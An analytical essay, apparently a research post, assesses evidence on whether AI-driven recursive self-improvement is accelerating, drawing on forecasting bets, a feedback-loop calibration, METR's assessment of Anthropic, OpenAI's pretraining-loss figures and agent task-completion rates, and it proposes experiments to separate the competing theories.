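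In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for bets that would be settled sooner, and found few. Christiano expects smooth trends throughout, but Yudkowsky's theory is mostly about what happens after AI passes some threshold, so it predicts little about the years before. They did disagree about how soon an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that this would happen by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems.

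Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of about 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one. But the bet is weak evidence about self-improvement. Both men thought gold unlikely, and the win came mainly from human researchers finding better ways to train models to reason.

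### Forecasts that have come due

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made many more checkable predictions. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Later gradings of the scenario point in opposite directions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the scenario's figure for the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability is 111 times what OpenAI observes in its own research and 114 times what Google observes. Progress can be ahead of a forecast on one quantity and far behind it on another,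 so it matters which quantity the theory depends on. For an intelligence explosion, that is the speed of research, and task length matters only as a guide to it.

It is too early to judge other forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

Setting a threshold in advance does not guarantee a clear answer either. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data but concluded only that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed this threshold.

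### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues offer a threshold that outsiders can check. They multiply three terms into the strength of the feedback loop:

$$L = r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Here $r$ is the returns to research, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. If $L$ is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or hardware.

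They set $r$ to 1 because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), defining capability so that each ECI point is the same proportional gain. Across existing models, ten times the training compute is associated with about 15 more points, so the elasticity of capability to compute is about 6.5. They assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

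Nobody has measured the middle term, so they solve for the value that would bring $L$ to 1. That value is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To see how close companies are, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as productively with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

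$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point. That gives an $L$ of 0.56. To reach the threshold on average over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold.

A loop below the threshold can still speed progress up considerably. Suppose $L$ is 0.5 while staff and hardware keep growing at their old rates. Each gain they produce makes AI a better researcher, which yields a further gain half as large, then a quarter, and so on. If $L$ stays constant, capability eventually grows faster than it would without the loop by a factor of

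$$1 + L + L^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-L}$$

The table shows what happens to both numbers when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | L | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| AI raised productivity 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a third of the weight in research | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
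| Efficiency does half as much for capability as computing power does | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Returns to research are 1.89 | 1.06 | No limit |
| Efficiency grew 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 1.18 | No limit |
| Half the gain, in logarithms, came in the last four points | 1.13 | No limit |

Several of the assumptions that lower $L$ are more realistic than the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers gave 1.4- to 2-fold. Both figures describe people's own work, but research also needs experiments. The assumptions that raise $L$ also use published estimates, 1.89 for the returns for language models and 10-fold for efficiency growth, though both are at the high end.

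The last row is harder to dismiss. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average is still 9% per point, but the latest value is 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be rising. So their calibration is decent evidence that the loop has not been self-sustaining on average since early 2025, but only weak evidence about the newest models.

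### What each theory predicts

The next table shows what each theory predicts for three kinds of record while staff and hardware keep growing. Nobody wrote these predictions down before the data appeared, so a good match is weaker evidence for a theory.

| Record | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Flatten | Rise in a straight line, perhaps steeper than before AI helped | Keep bending upwards |
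| Pretraining loss | Soon barely falls | Falls by slightly less each year | Falls faster with successive models |
| Share of research tasks that AI completes alone | Levels off, or rises without speeding up research | Rises, and research runs faster by a constant factor | Rises, and research keeps getting faster |

### Capability scores

From August to October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI. METR's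 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of these findings.

If the loop caused the whole doubling and had already had its full effect, $L$ would be 0.5, close to the 0.56 from the calibration. With a speed-up of 1.4, $L$ would be 0.29. But a loop with $L$ above 1 would also pass through a twofold speed-up before going higher. A single measurement of "twice as fast" is therefore evidence against a fizzle, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two theories. Distinguishing them requires observing whether the speed-up settles or keeps growing.

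The recent speedup also has a good explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that is still being updated, that the slope of the ECI trend for the best models had already doubled in 2024. OpenAI's models caused that break, when the company began training them to reason. Anthropic's models show no break then, but their slope had a similar doubling in late 2025, so each company sped up once. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training later, and coding agents contributed little to its speedup.

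Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, examined this kind of question by fitting several curves, including a hyperbola, and comparing how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of its four measures showed acceleration. On those three, the best model was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other line. A one-off change of method produces that pattern. An explosion should eventually produce something closer to the hyperbola, though the two patterns would be hard to tell apart over a short range.

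dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart for Anthropic and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, because he had not expected a modest gain in ECI to add so much research labour. He also argues that extra labour has already sped up research about twofold without computing power running short, and that this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. It seems to rule out only very strong claims. With equal weights on labour and computing power, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 caps the speed-up from extra labour at twofold. At 0.7, the figure from American manufacturing, the cap is more than twice as high, and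 research has not come near it. Davidson says that computing power could still become the bottleneck later.

He also argues that if nostalgebraist is right and AI did not cause the faster progress, then the same research effort produced more progress than expected, which raises the estimate of $r$. This inference is weaker if reasoning training was a lucky find that will not recur.

### Pretraining loss

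Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its main stage of training, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures and argued that companies should use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

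Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

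At face value this is the clearest sign of acceleration in any public record, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that facts already known at the time could explain it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once, and it could then train larger models on the computing power it had accumulated. On this account, human researchers did most of the work before the break, and the graph shows when that work produced results.

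The earlier line supports this reading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A sevenfold increase in slope is easier to reach when the earlier line is so flat. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, when loss reached 0.76, it fell by an average of about 0.043 a year, only twice the slope of the earlier line.

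The measurement has problems too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into units for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not be adjusted for that. This could distort the early part of the record, but it would not create a break in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

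Loss is also not the same thing as capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but points out that the curve leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores overall.

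OpenAI's loss now breaks its trend, while ECI does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December about this gap. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a long output. Progress has sped up sharply if loss is the better guide, but if ECI is, the break in loss has so far made little difference to what models can do.

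The next few models should help show which explanation is right. OpenAI's loss should start to fall more slowly as the backlog runs out if the company was catching up, and should keep falling steeply if AI researchers are driving the change. But loss also falls when a company trains a larger model, so OpenAI would have to publish the training compute for each model before anyone could say how much of the fall came from software.

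### Research tasks that agents complete

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, 18 November edition) reports on tasks that OpenAI researchers gave to AI agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

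This is evidence against a fizzle in which agents stop improving well short of useful research, but it does not show that research keeps getting faster. If agents instantly did 46% of all the work, which is a generous assumption, and people took as long as before on the rest, research would run 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. At 23%, it would run about 1.3 times as fast. If people still have to do a quarter of the work, research can run at most four times as fast, so the extent to which success rates stay uneven matters more than their average.

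The success rate can mislead in either direction. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may pick ones they expect to go well, which would make the agents look more capable than they are. But as agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks of the same length, and the success rate would understate the gain. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

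### Naam's sceptical reading

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but denies that this will lead to runaway progress. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He argues that just maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI, and that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

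The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives almost the same range under plausible assumptions. If labour has a third of the weight in research and AI makes people two to four times as productive, $L$ is between 0.09 and 0.19, so the loop is 5 to 11 times too weak. His number is defensible, but it has the calibration's main weakness of averaging over a period when AI was becoming more useful.

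Naam's estimate can also be tested, because an $L$ of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up progress by at most 1.25 times. METR's central estimate, published after his September essay, is about 2 times, or 1.8 if AI caused 80% of the increase, so the two estimates can't both be right. Naam could point to the low end of METR's range, to the figure of 1.4 for all companies, or to reasoning training as the real cause. If another year of data showed an AI-driven speed-up well above 1.25, his estimate would be wrong.

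In November he added the comparison of task lengths. Converting ECI scores into METR's measure suggests that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as those it reliably completes inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it reliably completes inside Google. This is a strong objection to reading benchmark results as a description of research work, but a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because a constant gap delays a trend without changing its shape. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months if each takes 131 days. His more important finding is that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, progress inside OpenAI is slower and not just delayed, but four months is very little data for such a conclusion.

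The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) also expects no runaway. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff, though he still expects a year or more of rapid progress. The economist Noah Smith (2026), who published Naam's essay, calls himself agnostic. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he doubts that safety discussions should centre on the question. He may be right, but that would not show whether Naam's estimate is correct.

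### Measurements that would separate the theories

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share without giving away their methods. Figures for the training compute of models released since 2024 would improve estimates of how fast efficiency is growing and show how much of the recent fall in loss came from larger training runs. They also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, and for a breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

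That last share would let us estimate the strength of the loop without a survey of productivity. If a company spends its money well, the share it spends on running AI researchers measures how much research effort depends on them. One extra ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30% more copies, in logarithms, so the middle term of the calibration is that percentage times the spending share. For that term to reach 0.15, the share has to be at least half, even at 30%. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If a company spent as much on agents as on staff, and twice as much on experiments, the share would be a quarter and $L$ would be between 0.24 and 0.49. No company has published its actual share. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in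 six months, so an old figure would be of little use.

A randomised trial could measure the middle term directly. A company would give some teams its newest model and others one that scores four ECI points lower, then compare their research output. The teams with the better model should produce about 1.85 times as much if the term is at the threshold, and 1.4 times as much if it is 9% per point. The trial would have to measure finished research, since the amount of code written or hours saved could rise without speeding up discoveries.

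Another experiment would address the question about bottlenecks that past data could not settle. Ho and Whitfill want companies to vary researchers and computing power deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each. Because that is expensive, they propose replacing the extra people with AI labour or, more cheaply still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

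Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights and no duplicated work, the standard formula predicts the following output when labour increases and computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times the output | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times |

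With labour and compute weighted equally, doubling a team's labour multiplies its output by about 1.33 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and by about 1.41 if it is 1. No manager can reliably detect that difference. A tenfold increase in labour separates the two cases more clearly, so with equally noisy results an experiment would need only about a ninetieth as many teams. Companies could never hire ten times as many people for a trial, but they can run ten times as many agents. The teams should also work on problems at several model sizes, because extra labour may look productive in small experiments and still be limited by the need for large ones.
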